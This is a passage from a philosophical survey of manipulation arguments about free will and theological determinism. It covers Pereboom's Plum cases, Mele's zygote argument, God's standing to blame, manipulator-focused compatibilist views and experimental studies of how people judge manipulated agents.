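Rogers's conclusion is conditional, so a compatibilist can accept it and argue that, because agents determined by nature are responsible, agents controlled by God are too. This is the hard-line reply, that a suitably manipulated agent is free and responsible. Other compatibilists give the soft-line reply, that manipulation removes freedom in a way that ordinary determinism does not. McKenna, who coined both terms, accepts the soft-line reply when the manipulated agent clearly fails some compatibilist condition. But he thinks it usually only delays the problem, because the incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that the agent meets the condition. To prevent this, the compatibilist would need a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free choice, and McKenna sees no good one.

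Gary Watson made much the same point in 1999, in a passage that Cyr quotes. Whatever conditions a compatibilist thinks sufficient for freedom, she must allow that people in a deterministic world could meet them. A super-powerful being could deliberately create such a world by bringing about the right starting conditions under the right laws. So the compatibilist must accept that some free and responsible people could be the products of a designer. Watson assumes that freedom does not depend on the origins of the agent's character, an assumption some soft-liners reject. But if God is the designer, this is role D, and Cyr concludes that a hard-liner about natural determinism has to be a compatibilist about theological determinism too.

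The reply is harder to apply to role E, in which God causes Ana's decision with no natural causes in between. Most compatibilists require Ana's desires or reasons to help bring about what she does. If her sympathy for the owner did not contribute to the decision, she would not meet their conditions, and even a hard-liner could say she was not free.

McKenna's version of the hard-line reply begins with Case 4 and works back to Case 1. He asks the reader to imagine Plum as a man who grew up learning right from wrong and who can feel remorse or pride at what he has done. Someone undecided about determinism should not be certain that this man is not responsible, since that is the question in dispute. Pereboom says that there is no relevant difference between any case and the next. If so, the reader should not be certain that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 either. This conclusion is much weaker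 than Frankfurt's claim that someone with a manufactured character is responsible for what it leads him to do. McKenna thinks it is enough, because the incompatibilist is the one offering the argument, and the argument fails if its opening claim is in doubt.

Pereboom answered in 2008 that McKenna had misdescribed the undecided reader. Someone who believed that no further inquiry could settle the matter would carry her uncertainty over from Case 4 to Case 1. But an open-minded reader is looking for help in deciding, and Case 1 may provide it. If she finds it obvious that Plum is not responsible there, she has learned something about Case 4. McKenna concedes that Case 1 should make such a reader somewhat more inclined towards incompatibilism, and that this counts as a reason in favour of the view. He denies that the reason is decisive, partly because we learned to use the concept of responsibility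 among people whose actions come from genes and upbringing, which makes our judgements about people controlled by neuroscientists less reliable.

Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on which judgement deserves more trust. Rogers finds it more intuitive that the manipulated agent is not responsible, and thinks that the burden of proof therefore lies with the compatibilist. Sartorio suggests an explanation of this intuition that would make it less trustworthy. A member of a firing squad may feel less responsible than a lone gunman would, although the other shooters arguably do not reduce his responsibility. Similarly, the neuroscientists' presence may make Plum seem less responsible than he is.

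One test of this explanation is to remove the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman whose character is transformed overnight, much as Sally's was, but by a freak electromagnetic storm. Anyone who thinks Natalie is not responsible for the killing that follows cannot be reacting to a manipulator, because there isn't one. But this test bears only on mid-life manipulation, because without Diana, Ernie is just an ordinary man in a deterministic universe, and people already disagreed about whether such a man is responsible. Sartorio's explanation is therefore more plausible for original design than for cases like Sally's.

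### The Body Manipulator

Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, tries to find cases so extreme that even a hard-liner will excuse Plum, and then to work from them to Pereboom's Case 1. A mad scientist attaches a device to Plum's arm. When she presses a button, his arm rises and his finger pulls the trigger of a gun, while he looks on in bewilderment. Plum has not done anything, and everyone agrees that the scientist killed White. She next puts the device in the motor neurons of his brain, with the same result. Finally she moves it into his cerebral cortex, where the signal moves his arm and also makes him reason egoistically and want White dead. Moore argues that if Plum was not responsible when she stimulated one part of his body, stimulating another part should make no difference. Plum even seems doubly manipulated, since the scientist has also given him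 the motive that will lead the police to blame him.

A hard-liner will answer that in the last case Plum wants to kill White and acts on his own reasoning, so he now meets the compatibilist conditions. Moore therefore divides the change into smaller steps. The scientist first gives Plum only a sudden, reflex-like intention to shoot. Then she adds a desire to kill White and some reasons for it, while suppressing his moral reasoning. Next she leaves his moral reasoning intact but strengthens his egoism so that it outweighs that reasoning. Last, she stimulates the brain region that makes him want to be the kind of person who has this desire. Moore asks why one more electrical intervention should suddenly make Plum responsible.

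The description "one more electrical intervention" leaves out that the intervention changes Plum from someone moved by a desire he does not identify with, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, into someone like the willing addict. Frankfurt thinks this difference matters however it comes about, and his reasons do not involve scientists. The small size of each step does not help Moore much, because many small steps can add up to a large difference, as in gradual balding. Moore is right that hard-liners will disagree about where in the series Plum becomes responsible, but this is the old disagreement among compatibilists about what freedom requires, and it does not show that Plum never becomes responsible.

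Maria Sekatskaya constructs a series of cases that goes the other way. In the first, a colleague tells Plum something about White that makes him want to kill her, and he does. In the second, the colleague is a neuroscientist in disguise. In later cases the neuroscientist makes Plum hallucinate the conversation, then gives him a false memory of it instead, and finally produces the desire directly. Sekatskaya thinks that Plum is responsible throughout. Moore replies that her first case does not specify whether forces beyond Plum's control completely cause him to act. Moore says Plum is not responsible if they do, but may be if they do not. But no compatibilist accepts this test, because it is incompatibilism applied to Plum. Without it, the two series do little to settle the dispute.

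Moore has a better argument against hard-liners who ask us to take Plum's point of view, with its reasons and regrets. Suppose Plum can observe his brain as well as his thoughts. He notices the scientist's electrical jolt, sees his brain chemistry change, and feels himself becoming more selfish as it changes. He would find it hard to regard his decision as simply his own. A compatibilist can reply that the brain events are his reasoning, described in other terms, so watching them does not show that his reasons have no effect. But the jolt is not part of his reasoning, and it explains why he reasons as he does. Moore also points out that a stalemate over Plum is not as good for compatibilists as McKenna supposes. Compatibilists accept that causes beyond our control determine what we do, so they have to explain why this does not matter. Libertarians deny this, so they have nothing to explain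 here, although they face other difficulties.

### The cost of the hard line

Even if the hard-line reply is consistent, it may be hard to believe. Patrick Todd argued in 2011 that it makes compatibilism harder to accept. He asked whether the "raw deal" that the neuroscientists gave Plum could really be irrelevant to what he deserves. Todd also pointed out that an incompatibilist need not show that manipulation removes all responsibility. If Plum is even slightly less blameworthy in Case 1 than a compatibilist's conditions imply, and the cases don't differ in any relevant way, then determinism must reduce everyone's responsibility.

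According to Khoury's *Manipulation and mitigation* (2014), Hannah Tierney replied on behalf of compatibilists that they can admit that manipulation mitigates responsibility. McKenna also concedes this but does not accept that it settles the matter. The concession is awkward for a hard-liner, because if Plum's blame is reduced in Case 1 and nothing relevant changes before Case 4, it should be reduced in Case 4 too. Determinism would then be a partial excuse, though perhaps a weak one.

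To make the hard line easier to accept, McKenna draws on Nomy Arpaly's observation that people's characters sometimes change radically without manipulation. A devoted partygoer loses interest in parties and becomes a workaholic, someone who never wanted children is overwhelmed with love on seeing their newborn, and others undergo religious conversions they cannot explain. We usually still hold these people responsible. McKenna adds the example of Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life is short and should not be wasted, and this belief shaped everything she did afterwards. Ann regards this part of her history as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for how she lives.

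Mele objects that people who remain responsible through such changes have a chance to accept or reject them. This is probably true of many converts and new parents. McKenna answers that some of these changes bypass any such choice, and Ann's experience at least came too early in life for her to have much say. One might object instead that nobody planned what happened to Ann. Pereboom cannot use this objection because his argument depends on the claim that it makes no difference whether neuroscientists or blind causes produced Plum's egoism. He accepts that Ann's case counts against him, and suggests that we can celebrate what she has made of her life without thinking that she deserves credit for it.

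The examples help the hard-liner less than McKenna hopes, for a different reason. We are not told that Ann's childhood and the laws of nature settled every later decision she made. We may hold her responsible because we assume that she could have responded to her parent's death in more than one way. If so, a libertarian can agree with us about Ann and still excuse Plum. The examples show that an unchosen change of character is not enough to excuse someone, but not that we would judge the same way if we were convinced that the change had fixed everything that followed. Cyr offers another answer to Todd, arguing that similar stories about manipulation are a problem for libertarians as well as compatibilists.

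### God's right to complain

Todd has a separate argument about the manipulator, who does not seem entitled to blame his victim. A compatibilist will say that the victim is blameworthy and the manipulator merely lacks the standing to blame him, as a habitual liar lacks the standing to complain about someone else's lie. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd (2012) argues that this explanation fails on compatibilist assumptions, and that a better one is that the victim is not free and so not blameworthy. Applied to God, the argument is that God could not blame us for wrongs he determined us to commit, and that incompatibilism best explains why.

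The argument depends on what makes a person lose the standing to blame. Todd's *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* starts from G. A. Cohen's distinction between two ways of silencing a critic. One can reply that the critic does the same thing himself, or that he was involved in the act he is criticising. God does not steal, so a thief could hardly accuse him of hypocrisy, but if God determined the theft, he was involved in it.

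Todd uses two Nazi camp commanders to test whether involvement in a wrong is enough to remove someone's standing to blame others for it. Steffen, a typical commander, hears rumours of an escape and orders a soldier named Thomas to watch the fence and sound the alarm if he sees anyone. Thomas sounds the alarm, and the prisoners are caught and executed. Thomas should have let them go, but Steffen is in no position to tell him so. Jonas gives Thomas the same order, with the same result. But Jonas secretly opposes the regime and gives such orders only to keep a post in which he can save lives. He picked Thomas because he thought him the soldier most likely to show mercy. Jonas can blame Thomas, despite having given the order. Todd concludes that Steffen's involvement disqualifies him only because it reveals that he is not committed to the values that condemn what Thomas did.

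If that is the right account, a God who determines everything could still blame us. Todd compares him to an author who includes a lie in a script because the best script overall contains it. The author need not approve of lying. The theologian William Hasker had objected that it would be incoherent for God to be angry about a world that is exactly as he wishes. Todd replies that God may prefer this world all things considered and still wish, other things being equal, that it did not contain the lie. So compatibilists ought to accept that God could blame the people he determines. Todd finds this incredible and regards it as a reason to give up compatibilism. Cyr thinks compatibilists could accept the conclusion.

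Paul Russell, a compatibilist, takes a position in between. He holds that we could be responsible to one another for actions God ordains, but not to God, because there is too little causal distance between a controller and those he controls. Todd finds this puzzling. He says that if God has really made people free, that should create enough distance, and if it does not, perhaps they are not free.

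Capes, in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, offers the explanation that Todd says is missing from Russell. In his example, the Mafia has kidnapped the children of a psychologist named Jen and will release them only if she gets somebody to hit her in anger without telling him why. Jen knows that her patient George is sensitive about his looks, so she insults him until he slaps her, and the children come home safely. Nothing determined George to hit her. He believed that hitting people for insults is wrong, he could have restrained himself, and he deserves at least a little blame. Yet it would be outrageous for Jen to berate him or press charges. Capes is an incompatibilist, but he argues that a lack of freedom cannot explain why, since George was free.

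Capes's explanation is that Jen would be acting in bad faith. To blame someone in the full sense, with resentment or indignation, is to take a stand against what he did. Jen cannot honestly take a stand against the slap, because she wanted it and did everything she could to bring it about. This is so even if she opposes violence in general and regrets that this act was necessary. If theological determinism is true, God is in the same position. He may hate lying, but when someone lies, he wanted that lie, all things considered, and made sure that the person told it.

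Todd and Capes disagree about whether a general commitment to honesty is enough to entitle God to condemn the lie. Todd thinks it is, while Capes thinks God must also oppose this particular lie. Capes changes the story of the camp commanders to support his view. Suppose that to keep his post, Jonas needs an escaping prisoner caught. He chooses Mark, the soldier least likely to show mercy, and threatens to execute him if he disobeys. Jonas hates the regime as much as ever, but he cannot then blame Mark for sounding the alarm. If that is right, Jonas could blame Thomas in the original story because he had hoped Thomas would disobey him, and a God who determines everything has no such hopes. McKenna (2018), in *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument*, also disputes Todd's claim that incompatibilism best explains why the manipulator lacks standing.

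A theological determinist might reply that God foresees our sins without intending them, just as a parent might drag his children to a family party knowing that they will sulk, and can still scold them for it. But Capes points out that the parent would have made them behave well if he could. On compatibilist assumptions, God can make everyone behave well without taking away their freedom, so if he does not, the sins are presumably part of the plan. Capes accepts that God might not form a separate intention for each sin, but a typist types every letter intentionally without forming a separate intention for each one.

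Ana's freedom depends on her control over what she does, while God's right to complain about her actions also depends on what he wanted and what he did to get it. If God designed her as a contented thief, the owner of the wallet might justifiably resent her even though God could not. Capes's conclusion concerns only punishment and blame in the sense of moral anger, so God could still truthfully judge that Ana had done wrong, just as Jen could truthfully say that George should not have hit her. If God lacks standing to blame Ana because of what he himself wanted and did, his lack of standing is poor evidence that she is unfree, and Todd's argument for incompatibilism loses most of its force.

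Even if Ana's choice is undetermined, she could be blameworthy while God lacks the standing to blame her. A God with middle knowledge might put someone in a situation because he wanted the sin he knew they would freely commit there. Capes says that this too might deprive God of the standing to blame, whereas merely allowing a sin for some other reason would not. Albo's Pharaoh is a troubling example. On Albo's reading, God strengthened Pharaoh's heart so that he could choose freely. But if God also did it because he knew Pharaoh would refuse and wanted the refusal so that he could multiply his signs in Egypt, then Pharaoh could be guilty and still question God's right to be angry with him.

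Praise is different, because a God who determined Ana to return the wallet would approve of what she did and could say so in good faith. Many people would still find it hollow for God to congratulate her on a decision he had settled before she was born. Bad faith cannot explain that reaction, but an incompatibilist can explain it by saying that she does not deserve the credit. Todd's argument may therefore be stronger when it is about praise than about blame.

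## Can a compatibilist say that control by God removes freedom but control by nature does not?

Some compatibilists do not want to praise Ana for a decision that God settled, but want to keep the belief that a determined choice can be free. They would like to say that Ana is free if the laws of nature settled her decision and unfree if God did. Cyr calls this combination of views untenable. To defend it, compatibilists need a soft-line reply, which Demetriou (2010) explains in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. They can show that the manipulated person fails a condition they already thought necessary for freedom. Or they can propose a new condition, if they have a reason for it other than that it gives the verdict they want.

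### Values changed behind the agent's back

In Mele's story, the psychologists give Sally values copied from Chuck, who trained himself out of his scruples. When Sally and Chuck kill, they have the same values and reason about equally well, yet many readers blame only Chuck. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe one common explanation as a bypassing view. Adults can assess, endorse, and keep or revise their values. Chuck used these capacities to become a killer, but the psychologists bypassed Sally's.

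Bypassing cannot be enough to excuse someone, because many everyday influences also involve it. Mele's example is Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Several times a day he feels an urge to eat one, which he can always resist but sometimes doesn't. Suppose a manipulator gives him one such urge a day by flashing subliminal messages, and Carl gives in about one time in twenty. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on where the urge came from.

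He therefore asks for much more than bypassing. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, quotes his condition in full. In simpler words, a person is not directly responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, something bypassed his capacities and suddenly and radically changed his values, so that the action now attracts him. He did not consent to this and is not responsible for it.
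4. As a result, either he cannot bring himself to do anything else, or he could do so only because of other newly installed values that are radically unlike his old ones.

The inability in the fourth clause is the kind Martin Luther expressed when he supposedly said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." His reasoning was working properly, and it left him only one thing to do.

If God turns an honest Ana into a contented thief overnight, Mele's condition excuses her for keeping the next wallet she finds. The condition also applies when God makes someone better. Suppose Ana freely made herself into someone who would never consider returning a wallet, and God makes her honest while she sleeps. She gets no direct credit for the first wallet she returns. But the condition would not apply if she had prayed for the change, because she would have consented to it. It also would not apply if God changed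 her slowly over many years.

Pharaoh's hardening also happens in the middle of his life, without his consent, so it is the sort of change bypassing theorists worry about. Whether they should excuse him depends on what the hardening changed. If God had made a merciful king cruel, Pharaoh would be in Sally's position. But in Exodus he refuses from the beginning to release the Israelites, so refusing was never unthinkable to him. If McAffee is right that God strengthened a king who was already defiant, Mele's condition does not excuse Pharaoh.

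Pharaoh may have a better excuse on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory. For moral responsibility, they require that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and also be the agent's own. Roughly, someone makes a process his own by growing up to see himself as a fair target of praise and blame for what it leads him to do. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses this requirement to excuse Plum in Case 1, where the neuroscientists interfere directly and immediately. If God interfered with Pharaoh's reasoning in the same way, Pharaoh did not act from a process of his own, even if he had been defiant for years.

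Neither theory excuses people whom God designed from the start. Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to erase, and he acquired his capacities in the normal way. Pereboom reports that Fischer thinks responsibility is compatible with initial design, "as in Leibniz's theological determinism". Leibniz held that God compared all the possible worlds and created the best one, including everything its inhabitants would do. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), Fischer imagines that when Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him, they have quite specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. He argues that their intentions are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible when he does it. Fischer therefore gives a soft-line reply about Plum in Case 1 and a hard-line reply about God in role D.

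### Interrupting a decision

Other compatibilists look at the process of deciding. Demetriou discusses the 2001 version of Case 1, in which the neuroscientists produce all of Plum's states from moment to moment. She asks how this can be true if, as Pereboom also says, Plum regulates his own behaviour. If the neuroscientists only pass on signals from one of Plum's states to the next, as a prosthesis might, then Plum controls what he does and a compatibilist has no reason to excuse him. If instead they choose which state to produce next, Plum's own states do not cause anything. His desire to kill White does not affect his deliberation, and his deliberation does not affect his decision. Demetriou calls this suppressive manipulation and argues that its victim is not an agent. She thinks this is true even if the neuroscientists happen to choose exactly the states that Plum would have had without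 them. In an ordinary deterministic world, by contrast, a person's earlier thoughts do cause his later ones.

In the newer version of Case 1, the neuroscientists only press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more egoistic, so Demetriou's argument does not obviously apply. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum's decision is still not his own act. He starts from Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire has caused the movement that would satisfy it, but in the wrong way, so he did not let go intentionally.

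A desire or intention can also cause a movement in the wrong way when it does so through somebody else's intention. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can tell what a patient intends to do and decides on one occasion to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry it out. The patient's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moved was up to the neurophysiologist, so philosophers widely agree that the patient did not move it. Buckareff thinks the same is true of Plum's decision. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists know this, intend him to decide on murder, and alter his brain so that he will. Plum begins the process of deciding, but they guide it to its conclusion.

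Buckareff adds that this does not depend on determinism. He thinks the decision would still not be Plum's own if the neuroscientists had only made it more likely. This is harder to accept, because Carl's manipulator also intends a particular result and makes it more likely by working on Carl's brain, yet Carl surely eats his snack intentionally. Buckareff could say that Carl, unlike Plum, still guides his own deliberation because he can resist the urge. But Pereboom's newer Plum also reasons about what to do, so Pereboom can ask how much more Plum would need to guide his own deliberation.

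Role E is the clearest case for these views. If Ana's sympathy for the owner contributes nothing there, then on Demetriou's account she has not really decided anything. Occasionalists, who hold that God is the only real cause of anything that happens, would have to accept that there are no human agents. Pharaoh is more like Buckareff's Plum. He is deciding whether to release the Israelites, and God intervenes to settle what he decides.

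Buckareff makes an exception for interventions that only help someone decide. If a surgeon implants a device that takes over the function of damaged tissue in Plum's prefrontal cortex, the resulting decisions are still Plum's. Albo's interpretation of Exodus fits this exception well. On his reading, God strengthens Pharaoh against terror so that Pharaoh can make his own decision.

These views do not apply to role D, because a God who chooses the laws and the first state of the world does not interrupt anything. Ana's sympathy affects her deliberation, and her deliberation produces her decision. Demetriou calls cases like this "create and release", as opposed to "create and tweak", and admits her argument does not cover them. She thinks the hard-line reply is often adequate there. Buckareff leaves original design open too. Even if God has to keep the world in existence at every moment, this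 need not amount to constant tweaking. If God also sustains the power of Ana's sympathy to move her, her thoughts still cause one another, and she is the kind of agent Demetriou has in mind.

### Being subject to another person's will

A compatibilist who wants to excuse the people God designed, but not the people nature produced, has to say that the designer himself makes the difference. De Marco and Cyr call such theories manipulator-focused. Turner's Independence principle is one example. It holds that nobody acts freely if someone else knowingly arranged for them to be determined to act that way.

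Gideon Yaffe gave an early version in 2003. He imagines someone who keeps a child in a dark room from an early age to make him too docile ever to rebel against a certain monarch. Another child suffers the same confinement by misfortune and becomes just as docile. If the first child had started to become rebellious, his captor would have intervened, but nobody would have stopped the second. Yaffe concludes that manipulators leave their victims with fewer possible lives than blind causes do. If God has decided what Ana's life will be, no other life is open to her, because he would have counteracted anything that might have led her to a different one.

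De Marco and Cyr point out that the captor's readiness to intervene cannot be the whole explanation. If the psychologists died as soon as they had altered Sally, she would seem no freer. In Frankfurt's example, Black is just as ready to intervene, yet Jones seems responsible because Black never does.

Robyn Repko Waller's version requires an actual intervention. On her account, a person deserves less praise or blame for an action than she otherwise would if someone else effectively intends her to do it and intervenes to bring it about. An intention is effective only if the intended action happens. The principle does not apply if the person deliberately caused the other to have this intention, as Ana might by asking a hypnotist to make her honest. Diana effectively intends Ernie's action, so he deserves less blame than Bernie, his exact double whose zygote formed in the usual way. God effectively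 intends Ana to return the wallet in both role D and role E, so she deserves less praise.

How much less is hard to say. Suppose Carl is cranky, and he eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggests it. His case meets Waller's conditions as fully as Ernie's does, and so does any case in which somebody obeys one of God's commandments because God gave it. Waller replies that a suggestion might reduce someone's responsibility only slightly, and that Diana's influence is more serious because it dictates everything Ernie does. De Marco and Cyr answer that Diana might care about only one of Ernie's actions. Their answer doesn't work for theological determinism, since God's decrees settle everything Ana does.

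Waller's emphasis on intentions has a stranger consequence if God intends our good actions but only foresees our sins, as some theological determinists hold. Ana would then deserve reduced credit for returning a wallet but full blame for stealing one, although God settled both. Some theologians might welcome this, because they want to thank God for whatever good people do and blame people for the rest. But Ana has the same control in both cases, so her control can't justify the difference.

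Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias say more about why a manipulator should matter. On their theory, as De Marco and Cyr explain it, a person is fully free only if her own capacities are the causal source of her action. The causal source is whichever earlier factor has the strongest connection with the action. A connection is stronger if changes in the factor are a better guide to changes in the action, and if the connection would hold under more changes in the circumstances. For example, being shot in the heart has a stronger connection with dying than being shot in the leg, because a nearby doctor could probably save only the person with the leg wound.

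Suppose Ernie has just decided to steal something when he gets a text from his sister, who has landed on Mars. He is so proud of her that he forgets about the theft. With this change, his decision would not have led him to steal. Diana's decision that he steal still would have, because she would have foreseen the text and made a different zygote. The theft is therefore more firmly connected with her decision than with his, and she is its source. Nothing in Bernie's distant past is connected with his theft in this way. If the circumstances had been different, the earlier state of the universe would not have changed to ensure that he stole anyway.

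This theory applies even better to God than to Diana. If an all-knowing and all-powerful God has decided that Ana will return the wallet, he would have planned for anything that might have distracted her. In a universe without such a God, Ana's own decision is the source of what she does. So Deery and Nahmias give the compatibilist a reason to say that control by God removes freedom but control by nature does not.

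Tierney and Glick object in *Desperately seeking sourcehood* that the theory combines two kinds of connection that can conflict. In their example, as De Marco and Cyr summarise it, a mob boss orders a hitman to kill someone. The boss's decision has the more stable connection with the death, but the hitman's decisions are a better guide to when and how it happens, so neither man is the source. Tierney and Glick think that any way of resolving the conflict either gives implausible verdicts about responsibility or spoils the reply to manipulation arguments. But a God who decrees everything is not much like the mob boss, since he also settles when and how Ana returns the wallet.

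In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias also argue that compatibilists need not worry about Diana because nobody in a universe like ours could do what she does, even if determinism is true. Suppose you line up dominoes that will take five hundred seconds to fall, and the last one is supposed to switch on a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. As you push the first domino, radiation from a solar flare leaves the sun, and it arrives just in time to disable the switch. You could not have known about the flare, because no information travels faster than light. Diana would have the same problem on a much larger scale over thirty years. But this argument concerns beings who are part of the universe. A God who created space and time does not have to wait for signals from the sun, so the argument gives no reason to think that he could not design Ana's life.

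### The storm over Natalie's house

The usual objection to manipulator-focused views is that natural forces can do to a person whatever a manipulator can. In the standard example, an electromagnetic storm transforms Natalie's character. A bypassing theorist can excuse her as well as Sally, because the storm bypassed Natalie's capacities just as a psychologist would have. Waller cannot excuse Natalie, because nobody intended her to kill anyone, and Yaffe cannot either. Defenders of manipulator-focused views are often happy to accept this result.

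In Xiaofei Liu's example, a machine that nobody designed or controls sends out random radio signals that shape Plum's character and values and influence how he thinks. Plum eventually kills White. Liu argues that Plum is responsible because there is no relevant difference between these signals and the ordinary causes that shape people in a deterministic world. He also argues that if bypassing theorists excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world, and if they don't, they have adopted the hard-line reply.

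De Marco answers that Liu's example could describe two different lives. If the signals suddenly overturned values that Plum had held for years, he meets Mele's condition and is excused. Ordinary people in a deterministic world have not had this happen to them, so excusing him does not commit anyone to excusing them. If the signals have been part of Plum's environment since childhood, they look more like an odd kind of upbringing, and it is not so hard to believe that he is responsible. De Marco's distinction seems right, but it creates a problem for the manipulator-focused theorist, because Plum seems as blameless as Sally in the sudden version even though it contains no manipulator.

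The problem is worse if there is a God. Suppose God sent the storm that changed Natalie's values so that she would kill her neighbour. On Waller's theory, she deserves less blame than she would if God had merely let the storm happen. Yet the storm, her new values and her deliberation are the same in either case, and no court could find out which it was. If theological determinism is true, God decreed every storm, so no purely natural force has ever changed anyone.

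De Marco and Cyr also describe manipulators who make mistakes. In one case, the psychologists mean to alter Hallie but go to the wrong address and alter Sally, who then murders George. In another, a beginner turns the gentle Nelida into a murderer on his first attempt, but only by luck, since most of his later patients die. Nobody intended Sally to kill George, so Waller has no reason to reduce her blame. The beginner's decision is only weakly connected to Nelida's crime, so on Deery and Nahmias's theory Nelida herself is its source. Yet both women seem as blameless as Sally in the original case.

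Although God would not go to the wrong address or succeed by luck, these cases matter because they suggest that Sally's excuse never depended on anyone's intentions. A compatibilist could still say that overwriting excuses a person whatever causes it, and that being designed excuses a person for a separate reason. But then the compatibilist cannot use Sally's case as evidence that being designed excuses anyone. The evidence would have to be the judgement that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, and many people are much less sure of this than they are about Sally. De Marco and Cyr say that every existing account of manipulation has some counterintuitive result, and they do not think manipulator-focused views are bound to fail.

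### Two children

Cyr argues that the difference between Ernie and Bernie cannot matter. He considers the first action for which an undesigned Plum is responsible. Little Plum is tempted to snatch his sister's toy, but he leaves it alone because he sees that taking it would upset her and he wants to please their father. Like anyone's first free act, this one comes from a character he did not control.

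A duplicate of little Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life, as in Pereboom's Case 2, feels the same temptation, notices the same facts about his sister, and leaves the toy alone for the same reasons. Everything that counts in favour of holding the first child responsible is also true of the second, so they have equal control over this action. As they grow up, they still have equal control over everything they do, including the murder of White. If the undesigned Plum is responsible for the murder, the designed one is too. Cyr adds that someone whom God determines has no less control than someone whom neuroscientists programmed. A compatibilist about natural determinism should therefore be a compatibilist about theological determinism.

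One might object that the programmed child is a mere tool because he had no say in the values he started with. Cyr replies that the undesigned child had no say in his starting values either, which philosophers call constitutive luck. Another objection is that the undesigned child may already have had a little control over his character, even though he wasn't yet responsible for anything. Cyr doubts that control too slight to make a child responsible for his character could affect whether he is responsible for acting from it. The programmed child would also have had just as much control.

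The most serious reply is that responsibility may depend on a person's history as well as their control. Turner compares acting freely with being a genuine dollar bill. A perfect forgery looks exactly like a real bill and is worthless only because of where it came from. Similarly, two children could have equal control while only one of them is responsible. Cyr finds this ad hoc. If two people exercise the same control and are equally aware of what they are doing, he cannot see what would explain a difference in their responsibility. He thinks our reactions to manipulation cases are not enough to explain it, because they come from confusion about constitutive luck. The comparison with money supports him, because we can explain why a bill's origin matters. Money would be useless if anyone could print it. A defender of the historical condition needs a comparable reason why a designer's plans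 should matter to what little Plum deserves.

On Deery and Nahmias's theory, being the source of an action depends partly on how the action is connected with things outside the agent, so two children with identical abilities can differ in this respect. They therefore would not have to concede that the children have equal control. Cyr admits in a note that different kinds of control may be at work in these cases, and says he would like to consider the possibility further. If control includes not being under anyone else's control, his argument assumes what it needs to prove.

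That reading of "control" is more plausible for a murder that neuroscientists planned decades in advance than for a child's decision to leave his sister's toy alone. If God decrees everything, he decreed that decision, and on Deery and Nahmias's theory the child was not its source. But the child left the toy alone because he saw that taking it would upset her and he cared about that. If he had cared less, he would have taken it. It is hard to say what more he could have contributed if there had been no God.

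## What do experiments show about how people judge manipulated agents?

Some philosophers and psychologists have tested how people with no training in philosophy react to stories like those of Plum, Sally and Ernie. Participants, usually recruited through a website that pays for short tasks, read such stories and rated how far they agreed with statements about the characters.

### Bill and Dr Z

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, notes that most philosophers on both sides think a typical victim of manipulation seems unfree, but they disagree about why. Incompatibilists say people are reacting to the victim's lack of ultimate control, and many compatibilists say people assume that the manipulation has damaged the victim's mind. Sripada doubts that philosophers can settle this by reflection, because readers imagine the same story differently and are bad at identifying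 what causes their own judgements.

In one experiment, 240 people read a story about Bill, who hates Mrs White. Bill calmly weighs his options, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half the participants then read that a scientist, Dr Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his upbringing so that he would want to kill her. The other half read that Dr Z had planned to do this, but a family adopted Bill first, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the version without manipulation, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the manipulated version.

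Participants also said whether they thought Bill lacked important information, for example because nobody had taught him why killing is wrong, and whether the killing failed to reflect "the kind of person who he truly is deep down inside". Those who believed either tended to deny that he acted freely. Sripada estimated that 82% of the effect of Dr Z's plan on judgements about freedom came through these two beliefs. Once he controlled for them, whether Dr Z had raised Bill made no detectable difference.

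According to Sripada, people can think the killing did not express Bill's deep self, even though he endorses it, because most people do not think a baby's mind is blank. They imagine that Dr Z laid murderous values over a Bill who, like almost everyone, would have abhorred killing. Sripada therefore does not expect people to excuse someone like Ernie, whose designer never overwrites anything.

Sripada then gave 120 other people the manipulated version with an extra paragraph, in which Bill has learned right from wrong, knows the truth about Mrs White, and has core values that permit killing her. Of these people, 66% agreed that he acted of his own free will. If Sripada is right, ordinary people excuse the victims of manipulation for compatibilist reasons, and most would hold Plum responsible if they pictured him as Pereboom describes him. But 66% is well short of the 91% who agreed when there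 was no manipulation, so the extra paragraph did not remove the whole effect of the manipulation.

### Explained by something outside his control

Among other objections, Moti Gorin argued in *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013) that if participants think Bill fails the compatibilist conditions, Bill's case is unlike the ones incompatibilists rely on, in which the victim meets them. In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson raised a more specific problem, that two of Sripada's three statements about the deep self mentioned Dr Z. One was that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs White and did so "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". A participant might agree with this because she thinks Dr Z caused the killing, which is what an incompatibilist would object to.

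Björnsson repeated the study with 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two comprehension checks. He took Dr Z out of the deep-self statements and added a statement that the killing was "ultimately explained by factors outside his control". This time, 43% of the effect of manipulation on judgements about freedom and responsibility did not come through either of the beliefs Sripada had studied.

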